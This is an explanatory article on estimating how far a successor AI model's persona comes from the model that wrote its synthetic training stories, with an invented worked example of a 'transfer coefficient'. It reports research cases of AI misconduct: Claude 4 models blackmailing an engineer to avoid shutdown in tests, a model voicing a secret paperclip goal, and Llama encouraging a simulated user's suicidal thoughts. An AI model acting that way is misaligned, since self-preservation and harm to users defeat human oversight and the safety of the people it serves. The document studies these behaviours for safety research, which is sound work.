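# Measuring how much of an AI model's persona comes from the model that wrote its training stories

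## How stories written by one model come to train the next

AI assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT run on large language models, neural networks that developers train on large collections of text. Other models wrote some of that text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 lists "synthetic data generated by other models" among the training material, along with public web pages and private datasets.

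Some synthetic text is fiction. A developer asks an existing model to write stories about an AI system that behaves well, then trains a new model on them, hoping it will behave the same way. The existing model is the generator and the new model is the successor; many papers call them teacher and student. The stories may teach the successor what the developer wanted, but they may also pass on some of the generator's own values, preferences and habits of style, which the developer didn't ask for. To distinguish these effects, one has to know where stories enter a model's training and what they can change at that stage.

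### From predicting text to answering questions

Training begins with pretraining, which uses the great majority of the data. The network receives the opening of a document and predicts what comes next, and training adjusts its internal numbers to improve its predictions. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example from the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5. Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself, and David gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue such a passage sensibly, a network must track what Linda knows and what David wants.

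A base model can already act as a crude assistant. Given the transcript of a conversation between a user and a helpful assistant, it will most likely continue with another helpful reply. Developers then turn the model into a product through post-training, in which they train it on example conversations, reinforce helpful, accurate replies, and discourage harmful ones.

Midtraining comes between pretraining and post-training, and the term has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between the two, typically with less data than pretraining and more than post-training, and with specialised material mixed into general text. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, use it only for the last part of pretraining. Developers often use midtraining to improve skills such as mathematics,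 coding, reasoning and handling long documents (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*). Training on stories about well-behaved AI happens at the same stage but serves a different purpose. Researchers use the term synthetic document finetuning for training on machine-written documents that resemble ordinary pretraining text instead of chats.

The stories should change the model's persona. Minder and colleagues define a persona as the characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across documents from one speaker. Someone may write formally at work and casually to friends and still have one persona, because the same values lie behind both. An assistant's persona is the traits, values and manner that it keeps from one situation to the next. A single odd reply is therefore weak evidence about the persona, because a trait has to appear in many unrelated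 conversations to count as part of it.

### Why fiction could change an assistant

A story about an imaginary AI contains no instructions to the model or sample conversations with users, so it is not obvious why it would change how an assistant behaves. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, offer one explanation, which they call the persona selection model. According to this model, the network learns in pretraining to imitate a huge range of characters, including real and fictional people and AI systems. Post-training then selects one of these characters, the Assistant, and refines it, so a user who talks to Claude is mostly talking to that character. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short summary for general readers, compares discussing the Assistant's psychology to discussing Hamlet's.

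On this account, training a model on a piece of behaviour should make its Assistant more like the sort of character who would behave that way. Marks and colleagues use this to explain why models that learn to write insecure code in reply to simple programming requests may afterwards express a wish to harm people or take over the world. A person who slips security holes into someone else's program is probably malicious in other ways too.

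Two further observations bear more directly on stories. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model replied in German, although the training had included no demonstrations of German replies. In another experiment, researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about a secret goal that it should not reveal, and the model filled in the goal of making paperclips, a stock example from writing about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged that goal, and think the model drew on AI characters in its pretraining data.

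If bad examples get in this way, good ones might too, so one recommendation is to add stories about admirable AI systems to the training data. For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), researchers spent only about 500 dollars to have GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite write roughly a billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of documents. In each document, an AI faces a dilemma and takes either the good or the bad option. The eventual assistant behaved worse when the training data included more descriptions of bad AI conduct, and better when it included more of good conduct.

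The persona selection model remains a hypothesis, and Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete it is. They leave open whether the network might have its own goals behind the character, and whether the account will still hold as post-training grows longer. *Story Imprinting* (2026) found that assistants take up traits from human characters in stories, which the hypothesis does not easily explain. A story about two people in an office gives no direct evidence about who the Assistant is, and some of the traits were arbitrary quirks that probably match no character from pretraining. Measuring a generator's influence does not require settling these questions. If two successors differ only in which model wrote their training stories, and their behavior differs by more than chance would explain, then the choice of writer made a difference.

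### Anthropic's stories about an AI that behaves well

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic came to use such fiction. In invented test scenarios, the Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The team attributed this mostly to a gap in safety training, which had consisted largely of chats, whereas the tests had the model acting on its own with tools. In these unfamiliar situations, the model seems to have fallen back on what it had learned in pretraining about AI systems in dramatic stories. One sign of this is that misconduct was more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

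So the team tried to change those expectations by training a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about an AI that follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's long statement of how Claude should think and behave. They then trained it on generic chat transcripts. They trained a comparison model the same way but without the stories. The stories did not target blackmail or the other temptations in the tests, yet the model trained on them misbehaved significantly less.

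Later runs were larger. Training on a corpus of documents about the constitution, with an emphasis on positive stories, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The team also produced about 12,000 stories, some 30 million tokens, to demonstrate what it calls good "mental health". In these stories, a character sets boundaries, copes with self-criticism or stays calm in a hard conversation, while the narration describes its inner state. Adding them to the earlier datasets reduced blackmail and other misconduct in the tests by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

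Those factors do not isolate the effect of the stories' theme, because adding another 30 million tokens also enlarges the corpus. Kutasov and colleagues found that blackmail kept falling as their corpus of constitution documents grew, up to 350 million tokens. They acknowledge that any set of stories about a kind and ethical AI might work equally well.

It is also unclear how deep the change goes. In Anthropic's experiments, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, and the company has applied these techniques to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. But after the training, a model still gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what it believes itself. Minder and colleagues tested much smaller models, using short moral reflections instead of stories. They found that introducing the reflections only in midtraining made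 a model harder to trick into harmful answers but did not change how it ranked values. Spreading the same reflections through pretraining from the start did change the ranking.

The model that wrote Anthropic's stories varied by dataset. A base model wrote those for the first experiment. Its prompt contained the constitution, stated that Anthropic had asked Claude for stories about superintelligent AI, and presented the text that followed as Claude's. In effect, a model without assistant training was predicting what Claude would write. Claude itself wrote the wider collection of documents. It proposed types of document, split them into subtypes and wrote drafts, and a fresh instance of Claude then revised each draft before a final scoring step. Kutasov and colleagues do not name the model that wrote the 12,000 later stories. They compare several kinds of document, but they report no run in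 which a different model wrote from the same instructions.

Two of their results suggest that the effect of training depends a lot on what accompanies an action, such as the reasoning behind it. In the first, training on about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant declining temptations much like those in the tests lowered misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Training on replies produced under extra instructions, which drew out more reasoning about ethics, lowered it to about 3%, even though the assistant declined the temptation in both sets. In the second, Claude rewrote each reply in a dataset of advice to users with ethical problems while given the relevant part of the constitution, and leaving out this step made the misconduct rate 19 times higher. Both datasets were chats rather than stories, and Claude wrote them all, so neither result compares generators. Still, instructions that fix only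 what a character does leave the reasoning and tone to the generator, and in the first result the reasoning accounted for much of the drop in misconduct.

### What the developer ordered and what the generator added

A developer who commissions stories specifies a lesson and perhaps a length and a setting. The generator supplies the rest, including the characters' names and how they feel about their jobs. The commissioned content is whatever the developer asked for. The generator imprint is the part of the successor's persona that would differ if another model had written stories to the same instructions.

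One of the stories in *Story Imprinting* shows how the two could sit side by side. Shan asks Reese to help him name a range of cells in a spreadsheet so that he can reuse it in several formulas. Reese agrees and explains it correctly: select the cells, type a name such as SalesData, press Enter. In the narration, meanwhile, Reese's fingers stop mid-keystroke, "as though the mention of ranges had turned the air viscous". Suppose the developer had asked only for a helper who gives good advice about spreadsheets. The dialogue meets that request in full, and the distaste for spreadsheets would be the generator's own contribution. Anyone who checked the advice would pass the story. (In the actual experiment the researchers ordered the distaste on purpose, and used one model for the dialogue and another for the narration.)

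Models that write training stories can add details nobody asked for, which is a practical nuisance. Anthropic's instructions for its documents forbid the names Chen, Johnson, Miller, Smith, Martinez, Sarah and Emily, presumably because Claude kept using them. *Story Imprinting* addresses a less visible risk. If a generator is told that a character went to MIT, it may also make the character well paid and put them in Boston. The paper avoids this by using a placeholder when the stories are written and filling in the university's name at the end.

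Only some of these additions count towards the imprint. If all the available generators would have named the scientist Chen, switching generators changes nothing, and the name reflects something they have in common, such as the human text they all trained on. Other additions may leave no trace in the successor. An imprint is also always relative to a particular set of instructions and a particular alternative writer. A developer who bans the names Sarah and Emily, for example, takes over part of a choice that the generator used to make.

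There is some reason to expect a generator's preferences to affect its fiction. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user flips a coin to choose the model's next task. Heads meant a probability puzzle, and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water supply. The message stopped just before the result, and the model completed it with heads 88% of the time and tails 1%. Across 50 variants it leaned towards the task it preferred, while the base model it came from stayed close to even odds. The model was completing the user's sentence, so the Assistant's preferences had apparently affected words written for someone else, as almost all the words in a story are. The experiment did not involve fiction, but a post-trained generator might similarly steer its plots towards outcomes it favours, and a base model like the one used for Anthropic's first stories might do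 so less. Some traits may pass to the next model without appearing in the plot, because experiments on subliminal learning have transmitted traits through text that neither mentions nor depicts them.

Developers choosing a generator most need a way to measure its imprint. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained a small model on machine-written documents that promote compassion towards animals, and report that the choice of generator had substantial downstream effects. If the imprint is usually small, developers can choose a generator on price and prose quality. If it is large, they have to examine the generator's values first or split the work among several generators, and they should not use a model with a known fault. The measurement would also help when a later model shows an unwanted trait and someone must decide whether to rewrite the instructions,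 replace the generator or look for the cause in another stage of training. Outside auditors have the added problem of not knowing which model was the generator. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 discloses that language models supplied synthetic data, some of it from Anthropic models not on the market, but does not name any of them.

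## What "how much was inherited" means as a number

A developer may want to know whether a new model got 20% or 80% of its caution from the model that wrote its training stories. There is no standard formula for this, but one can build a working definition from the reasoning epidemiologists use to determine how a drug or operation affected a patient.

### Comparing two writers

*Causal Inference*, a standard textbook by Hernán and Robins (2020), begins with a patient called Zeus, who receives a heart transplant and dies five days later. The transplant caused his death if he would have lived without it. An effect in this sense is a difference between two outcomes, only one of which happens. The other is called the counterfactual outcome.

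The outcome is the successor model's score on a trait, such as how readily it defers to a human decision. The generator imprint on that trait is S_A − S_B, where S_A is the successor's score after training on generator A's stories and S_B is the score it would have had if generator B had written the stories from the same instructions.

Anyone reporting the number therefore has to say which writer B is. Hernán and Robins make the same point about medicine, where nobody can state "the causal effect of aspirin" without specifying a dose, a period and an alternative. Comparing training on A's stories with training on B's measures the effect of the choice of writer, while comparing it with training on no stories measures the effect of the stories as a whole, including everything the developer asked for.

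The treatment also has to be clearly defined. "Stories written by A" could mean many different corpora, depending on A's settings and whether it revised its drafts. When comparing generators, the rest of the training has to be the same for each one. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) trained three base models on between 1 million and 1 billion tokens of documents and put every version through the same three training stages. The result of a comparison holds only for the amount of text used, because ten times as many stories might affect the persona more.

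A developer can return to the same base model and train it again on B's stories, whereas Zeus's doctors can't run his life twice. Training involves some chance, so two successors trained on identical stories will differ a little. S_A and S_B are therefore averages over many runs.

### Why likeness is not enough

Comparing the successor with its generator is cheaper than retraining, but a shared trait may not have been inherited. Many assistants apologise a lot, for example, so a successor that does might also match a generator that wrote none of its training stories. The two models may have picked up the habit from the same human text or from similar post-training, or the developer may have ordered stories about apologetic characters. A developer who likes a certain manner might also choose a generator that has it, then train the successor towards it by other means.

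Biologists avoid this mistake by adding a comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* describes a heritable trait as one in which offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble a random member of the population. Even that test can mislead for models, because the ordered lesson may move every successor a long way, whichever model wrote the stories. A successor can then inherit something from its generator and still end up closer to a different generator.

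### The transfer coefficient

A 6-point gap between two successors is small if their generators are 60 points apart, but large if the generators are 7 points apart. To put the gap on a common scale, we give the generators the same test and call their scores G_A and G_B. We then assume that a successor's score is a constant, c, which is the same whichever model wrote the stories, plus a fraction, t, of its generator's score.

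S_A = c + t × G_A

S_B = c + t × G_B

The constant covers the base model, the post-training and the lesson that the developer ordered. Subtracting the second line from the first removes it, and dividing by the gap between the generators leaves the transfer coefficient:

t = (S_A − S_B) / (G_A − G_B)

If t is 0, changing the generator made no difference to the successors. If t is 1, the successors differ as much as their generators do, and in the same direction. A negative value means the more deferential generator produced the less deferential successor.

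Both halves of the idea have precedents. Kim and Choi (2026), in *A balloon effect*, study traits that pass through lists of numbers. They isolate the part specific to one trait by comparing traits with each other, and score students on how strongly they favour one name of a pair over the other. Breeders use the whole ratio. In *Artificial selection reveals complex genetic architecture of shoot branching*, biologists divided how much a selected line of plants differed from a control population by how much the chosen parents differed from their own population's average.

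Only the numerator is a causal effect in the strict sense. The ratio has the same form as one that Hernán and Robins use to estimate how much weight people gain when they quit smoking. They compare American states with high and low cigarette prices and divide the difference in weight gain by the difference in quitting rates. This works only if, among other conditions, prices affect weight solely by making people quit. The equivalent assumption here is that deference is the only difference between A and B that could make a successor more deferential. That is hard to believe, since A may also write longer scenes or calmer characters. A coefficient of 0.20 therefore means that a 10-point gap between the generators is associated with a 2-point gap between the successors, but it doesn't show which feature of the stories was responsible.

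### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer gives two generators the same instructions for writing stories about an AI that defers to human decisions. The developer also trains a control successor in the same way but without the stories. All the models take the same test, which scores readiness to defer from 0 to 100.

| Writer of the stories | Generator's score | Successor's score | Gain over the control successor |
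|---|---|---|---|
| Generator A | 80 | 62 | 17 |
| Generator B | 50 | 56 | 11 |
| None (control) | none | 45 | 0 |

The fraction of the gap that the successor covers can't be read as the share of a persona it inherited, because that fraction can exceed 100%. The model scores 45 without stories and 62 with A's stories, while A itself scores 80. The stories therefore covered 17 of the 35 points, or (62 − 45) / (80 − 45) = 49%. Taken alone, this result would suggest that the successor inherited about half of A's deference, but the same calculation for B gives 11 / 5, or 220%.

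The transfer coefficient is (62 − 56) / (80 − 50), or 0.20. The two results are so far apart because most of the gain had little to do with who wrote the stories. The stories added 14 points on average, bringing the successors to an average of 59. A's successor scored 3 points above that average, and B's scored 3 points below it. The straight line through the two pairs of scores is S = 46 + 0.20 × G. On that line, a generator that scored 45, the same as the control successor, would still bring its successor up to 55, so a generator can evidently write a character more deferential than itself.

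The common 14 points may include the effect of habits that writers A and B share. Detecting that effect would require a comparison with a third writer that lacks those habits.

The example also shows that judging by likeness can identify the wrong writer. A wrote the stories for its successor, but the successor's score of 62 is closer to B's score (12 points away) than to A's (18 points away). The 0.20 describes a difference between successors. A single successor's score can't be divided up in the same way, so 0.20 does not mean that a fifth of the 62 points came from A.

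An experiment in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) shows how large a common gain can be. The researchers told some copies of a model to love cats and others to hate them, and had each copy write lists of numbers. They then trained students on the lists and asked them which animal they loved. The original model named a cat 8% of the time, students of the cat-lovers 42%, and students of the cat-haters 39%. The rise was 34 points with a cat-loving teacher and 31 points with a cat-hating one, so the students mainly picked up the topic of cats. A researcher who had trained only the first group might have credited all 34 points to the teacher's love of cats.

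### Chance between training runs

Suppose the developer trained four successors on each generator's stories, and scores within each group had a standard deviation of 3 points. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is 3 × √(1/4 + 1/4), or about 2.1 points. Under the normal approximation, a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the 6-point estimate, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 1.8 to 10.2 points. Dividing by 30 gives a transfer coefficient between about 0.06 and 0.34.

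That interval excludes zero but leaves it unclear whether the imprint is slight or substantial. The t-distribution is safer with so few runs, and it gives a wider interval, from 0.03 to 0.37. Narrowing it to ±0.05 would take about 31 runs per generator, each of which requires training a model. These intervals also treat the generators' scores as exact, but that is a smaller problem because asking a finished model more test questions takes little compute.

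A standard deviation of 3 points is plausible, but it varies a lot from one measure to another. When researchers retrained models five times for *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025), the variance in accuracy ran from 0.07 to 18.22 across language tests, or standard deviations of about 0.3 to 4.3 points. There is less evidence about behaviour, and *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) describes the effect of training randomness on measures such as bias as largely unexplored, since few teams pay to repeat a run. The effect can be very large. When Amjith and colleagues also asked the three students of the cat-haters which animal they hated, one named a cat in 60% of its answers and the other two in under 1%, so the average of 20% is not close to any of the three results.

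A few runs also give a poor estimate of how much results vary between runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) trained one configuration three times and estimated a standard deviation of 4.4 points in accuracy, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. The repeats overturned five conclusions already written down. Yet the length of the model's reasoning hardly changed, at 132, 148 and 152 words. Three runs may therefore be enough for some traits but not for others.

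What the intervals cover also depends on what the team repeats. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026), each of five runs started from different initial values and took the training examples in a different order, but all five used the same teacher-written data. Intervals from such runs apply only to that dataset. If generator A happened to write an unusual number of stories about a ship's computer that obeys its captain, four runs on that corpus would all reflect the accident. To draw a conclusion about A as a writer, the developer would need to have it write a new corpus for each run, or at least for several of them.

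### More generators and more traits

Two generators give one ratio per trait. With more, the developer can plot each successor's average score against its generator's score and fit a straight line. The slope is the transfer coefficient, and with two generators it reduces to the formula above. Biologists estimate heritability in the same way. *The Heritability of Shell Morphometrics in the Freshwater Pulmonate Gastropod Physa* plots young snails' shell measurements against their parents' average across 12 families, with a separate line for each measurement.

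Extra generators also show whether a straight line is a fair description, which two generators alone cannot. If the invented example also includes a generator C, which scores 95 and whose successor scores 63, the slope over all three falls to 0.16, and the slope between A and C alone is only 0.07. Either deference passes on less well near the top of the scale, or the test no longer registers it there.

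Fitting a separate line for each trait assumes that deference in the generator affects deference in the successor, humour affects humour, and so on. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, dropped that assumption. They gave each teacher one of 30 preferences, such as a favourite colour, trained a student on each teacher's unrelated output, and measured how far the student had moved towards all 30. This gives a grid with a row for each teacher and a column for each possible answer. Subtracting the row and column averages, then adding back the overall average, leaves the movement specific to each pairing of teacher and answer, because it removes shifts that all the students share and any general rise or fall in one student.

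Before that adjustment, some other preference gained more than the teacher's own in 678 of 900 cases. For example, a teacher that liked emerald could raise its student's preference for green more than for emerald. With stories, a generator's deference might similarly appear in the successor as politeness, and a grid that compares only matching traits would miss it. One could fit every successor trait against every generator trait, but separating the generator traits' effects by ordinary regression requires more generators than traits. A developer has perhaps five suitable generators and dozens of traits to worry about.

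### What breaks the number

Scores with a maximum can hide an imprint. If post-training brings both successors to 99 out of 100, the coefficient will be close to zero, even if one of them would abandon the trait much sooner under pressure. The generators' scores can hide differences too, since two models that both score 99 may write very different characters. Harder questions reveal the difference. If those aren't available, the developer can test the successors before the training stage that brought their scores near the maximum, though the result then describes an unfinished model.

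A small gap between the generators makes the coefficient imprecise. In the smoking example, 25.8% of people quit in high-price states and 19.5% elsewhere. Dividing the 0.15 kg difference in weight gain by that gap of 0.063 gives an effect of 2.4 kg, with a 95% interval from −36.5 to 41.3 kg. If A and B were 3 points apart instead of 30, the run-to-run noise from the worked example would put a margin of about 1.4 either side of the coefficient. In that case it is better to report the difference between the successors in points, without dividing. That difference may still be important, because two generators with nearly equal scores can write stories that affect a successor quite differently.

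The formula also assumes that the stories' effect adds to that of the other training. Suppose a later training stage moves every successor's score halfway to 90. A's successor goes from 62 to 76 and B's from 56 to 73. The gap shrinks from 6 points to 3 and the coefficient from 0.20 to 0.10, even though the stories are the same. Another kind of post-training might widen the gap, for example by rewarding a habit that only A's successor had begun to show. *Prevention of MS Requires Intervention on the Causes of the Disease*, a paper on multiple sclerosis, compares causes that interact like this to the length and width of a rectangle, neither of which can be called the main cause of its area.

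Earlier training text may also matter. In *Alignment Pretraining*, models given positive synthetic documents misbehaved slightly less if researchers had first removed all other discussion of AI from the training text. This is weak evidence of an interaction, because the filtered models may have started from a different level of misbehavior. Still, we can't assume that a coefficient measured with one base model and one form of post-training holds for another.

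Finally, a generator with more of a trait may produce a successor with less of it. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) trained students on answers that different teachers gave to identical prompts. The best teacher scored 27.0 on the test and produced the worst student, at 19.7, while a middling teacher produced the best, at 22.8. The students did, however, copy how long their teachers reasoned. A negative coefficient between two such teachers would be a real effect of changing the writer, though "inheritance" is an odd name for it. Stories could have a similar effect if a very deferential generator kept writing about machines that rebel and suffer for it, and the successor learned to rebel.

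A fall below the starting level is weaker evidence. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), students named dogs 5.2% of the time after training on number lists from a dog-loving teacher in another model family, down from 10.1% before training. They may have learned to avoid dogs, or training on number lists may make that answer less common regardless of which model wrote them. Training students on lists from a teacher with no fondness for dogs would show which explanation is right.

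### One percentage for a whole persona

People will still want a single figure for how much of a persona came from the generator, but that figure depends on which traits are counted and how they are weighted. Suppose the coefficient is 0.20 for deference, 0.80 for sentence length and −0.10 for humour. The average is 0.30. If the developer adds paragraph length and a fondness for dashes, each at 0.80, the average rises to 0.50, although none of the models has changed. With only the original three traits, giving deference 80% of the weight and splitting the rest equally gives 0.23. The negative value for humour lowers all three averages, as if a reversed trait cancelled out an inherited one.

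Another measure is the share of variation among successors that comes from the choice of generator. That share depends on which generators are in the sample. Ten nearly identical generators would produce nearly identical successors, and chance would account for most of the remaining variation, even if every coefficient were 1. The geneticist Richard Lewontin made this objection to studies of human traits. *Diversity and its causes* recounts his argument that any split between genes and environment depends on the genotypes and environments in the population sampled.

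The share of variation also depends on weights, because someone still has to decide how much a point of deference counts relative to a point of humour. A developer who fears that a model will resist shutdown would give nearly all the weight to deference, while one who sells a writing assistant might reasonably give more to style.

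## Comparing the personas and values of generator and successor

To calculate a transfer coefficient, researchers need four scores from the same test, one for each of two generators and one for each of their successors. Any model can attempt the same arithmetic problem, but it is harder to devise a test of honesty or warmth that a large commercial generator and a small successor can both take, and whose scores mean the same thing for both.

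### Questionnaires and self-reports

The simplest instrument is a questionnaire with fixed questions. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) took multiple-choice questions from surveys of Americans and kept those on which the majorities of two groups disagree, such as 200 questions that divide Democrats from Republicans. A model's agreement score is the number of its answers that match the first group's majority, divided by the number that match either majority, so a score of 0.5 means the model leans toward neither group. If 120 answers match the Democrats, 60 match the Republicans and 20 match neither, the score is 120/180, or 0.67.

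This test works on any model that can pick an option. Liu and colleagues used it to show that political and religious leanings passed from Llama models to smaller students, some of them from other model families, through training on ordinary tasks with no opinion questions. But the score also depends on whether the model reasons before answering. Models that answered immediately favoured the majority view in their training data more strongly than the data did, while models that reasoned first stayed close to the data's proportions. If a generator reasons first and its successor does not, their scores could differ for that reason alone.

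Asking a model directly about its values works less well. In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet which of two values mattered more, for every pairing of 16 values, then inferred the same models' priorities from their choices in moral dilemmas. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked and first in their choices. The rank correlation between the two lists, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones, was −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude. Two random orderings of 16 items often differ by that much, so the stated values did not predict the choices. The stated values also varied more with the wording of the question than the choices did with the setting of the dilemma.

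This is a particular problem for measuring inheritance, because a successor might learn from its stories to describe itself the way the characters do without acting like them. On a questionnaire, that would look like a transferred value.

### Forced choices between traits

Other methods infer preferences from what a model does. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) gave a model two one-word traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one of them without saying which. The model then replied to an ordinary user request, and a second model judged which trait the reply showed. They repeated this 25,000 times with random pairs from a list of about 150 traits.

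The results determine each trait's Elo rating, a system from chess in which the winner of each match takes points from the loser, and takes more if the loser had the higher rating. Each trait appears in about 330 matches, enough to rank it even though each pair is compared only about twice. The full ranking gives a profile of the whole persona. Before any extra training, Qwen 2.5 7B favoured "methodical" and "formal", while Gemma 3 4B favoured "excitable" and even "anxious". Maiya and colleagues ran the test with three instructions, asking the model to choose the trait it would most like to adopt, the one that felt most like itself, or one at random. Using several wordings helps because a preference that appears under only one is poor evidence of a stable trait.

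They then trained three models from different developers to be loving, using a list of principles and example replies from a fourth model, GLM 4.5 Air. The average correlation between the three models' profiles rose from 0.44 to 0.87. Because all three had the same principles and the same teacher, the increase doesn't show how much each contributed. Training another set of models with the same principles and a different teacher would separate the two effects.

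### Moral dilemmas

Chiu and colleagues' dilemmas are similar but compare values instead of traits. In one, an AI that monitors research finds that another AI is exaggerating the benefits of an experimental drug. Reporting the exaggeration would be honest, but terminally ill children would lose access to the drug. If a model chooses to report it, that counts as a win for truthfulness over protection. Elo ratings computed from about 3,000 such choices rank the 16 values.

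The ranking of values hardly changed when models could reason at greater length, and it was usually similar for large and small models in the same family. But averaged over ten models, justice ranked 6.9 places higher when the action affected humans than when it affected other AI systems, and truthfulness ranked 3.8 places lower. Comparing a generator with its successor therefore requires giving both the same dilemmas.

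Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the dilemmas and labelled the values and risks behind each action. Human annotators who checked a sample mostly agreed with the value labels. The risk labels were worse. Minder and colleagues had two instances of a newer Claude model review 12,130 of them, and the reviewers judged only 43% correct and another 40% borderline. Removing the doubtful labels did not change which models appeared riskier.

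A ranking also leaves out how strong a preference is. Two models might both rank honesty first, even if one nearly always chooses it and the other chooses it only slightly more often than kindness. Elo ratings reflect the strength of a preference, but only relative to the model's other values, because each model's ratings are centred on the same average. A rate, such as how often the model chooses the honest action, is better for a transfer coefficient.

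Tang and Yen (2026) report such rates for both teachers and students in *Imprinting*. They trained one copy of Qwen3-32B to accept harm to people in pursuit of a goal and another to avoid it. They then had both teachers answer the same science and reasoning questions, and trained smaller student models on correct answers from one teacher or the other. The test put each model in charge of an operation and made it choose between pursuing its objective and avoiding a stated risk to people. The last column of the table gives each student's transfer coefficient.

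| Model | Avoids harm (harm-accepting version) | Avoids harm (harm-avoiding version) | Gap in points | Transfer coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, Qwen3-32B | 24.9% | 56.3% | 31.4 | none |
| Student, Qwen2.5-7B | 31.0% | 58.7% | 27.7 | 0.88 |
| Student, Granite-4.1-8B | 28.1% | 51.5% | 23.5 | 0.75 |

These are high coefficients, but the students trained directly on their teachers' answers, with no later training to weaken the effect. Stories followed by full post-training might transfer much less. The result also depended on which teacher and student models were paired. When Tang and Yen used Mistral models as teachers, the Granite students barely differed from one another.

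The test includes scenarios in which only property is at risk, to identify models that are merely timid. Students of the harm-avoiding Qwen teacher became more cautious in these scenarios than they had been before training, so part of what they learned was general caution. On two tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, the students showed no consistent order. The teachers themselves hardly differed on refusal (on one test, the two Qwen teachers complied with 5.5% and 5.0% of harmful requests), so these results don't show that refusal fails to transfer.

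### Conversations and longer tasks

Some traits appear only after several exchanges. In an automated multi-turn audit, one model plays a user and talks to the model under test. A judge, classifier or other measure then scores the transcript, giving the rate of some behaviour or a score for each turn. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) found that conversations about coding and practical tasks kept models in their usual persona, while emotional disclosures and demands that the model reflect on its own nature led them to depart from it. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts. A generator and successor that match on single questions might still differ in how long they keep up the persona.

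Audits need only text, so they work on any pair of models. But once the two models give different first replies, the simulated user responds differently to each, and the models are no longer being tested on the same conversation. Fixing the early turns avoids this. Maiya and colleagues had the untrained version of a model write the first reply, asked the trained version to "tell me more", and used a classifier to check whether the continuation was in the trained persona. A score of 1 would mean the classifier identified every persona correctly. With Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 0.79 when the model had been trained only on the teacher's replies, and 0.95 when the model had also been trained on text in which it described itself and talked to itself.

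Researchers can also compare how two models carry out a task. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) examines a coding model trained on work by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using 284 records of the teacher's work and 498 of the student's. The student adopted the teacher's full range of actions but relied more heavily on a few of them. Because the study covers only one pair of models, it is hard to know how much of that range any coding model with the same tools would share.

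### Directions inside the network

As a model processes text, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers called activations. Lu and colleagues looked for patterns in these numbers that correspond to personas. They told models to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded answers to 240 questions in each role. After a judge removed answers in which the model was not playing the part, the researchers averaged the activations over the rest to give each role a position. They then looked for the directions along which the roles differed most.

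In all three models the researchers studied, the main direction ran from fantastical characters to roles close to the ordinary assistant, such as evaluator or reviewer. They defined an "Assistant Axis" as the difference between the model's average activations when it acts normally and its average when it plays other roles. Projecting an answer's activations onto this axis shows how far the model has moved from its default persona. A similar procedure gives directions for 240 traits, such as calmness and sarcasm.

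Raw directions can't be compared between models with different internals, because the thousandth number in Llama's activations has nothing to do with the thousandth in Gemma's, and the lists may not be the same length. Researchers can still compare how the roles are arranged, such as whether two models put the same roles at the same ends of a direction, or where each model's default persona lies between the most extreme roles. Comparing the directions themselves is more reasonable if the successor started from the same network as its generator. In Gemma 2 27B, the main directions were nearly identical before and after the training that turned the base model into an assistant.

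Even the arrangement of roles may reveal little about inheritance. On the main direction, it correlated above 0.92 between every pair of models, although Google, Alibaba and Meta developed them separately, so a successor would probably match its generator there whichever model had written its stories. The second and third directions varied more. Qwen and Llama correlated at 0.89 on the second, while Gemma correlated below 0.61 with either, so these directions might be better places to look for a generator's influence. However, the method requires access to the network's internals, so only their developers can use it on generators such as Claude or GPT. Questionnaires, forced choices, dilemmas and audits don't require this access.

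### Early attempts to score imitation directly

In January 2025, before most of these comparisons existed, Lee, Zhou and colleagues proposed two measures of how much a model had learned from another model's output (*Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*). They wanted to know which well-known assistants had relied heavily on text from competitors.

Response Similarity Evaluation gives the same prompts to a test model and a reference model, here a version of GPT-4o. A judge model compares their answers in style, logic and detail and rates their similarity from 1 to 5. An earlier version of GPT-4o scored 4.24, Qwen-Max 4.17, DeepSeek-V3 4.10, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 3.74 and Llama 3.1 70B 3.63. Lee and colleagues concluded that the Qwen and DeepSeek models had imitated GPT more than Claude or Llama had.

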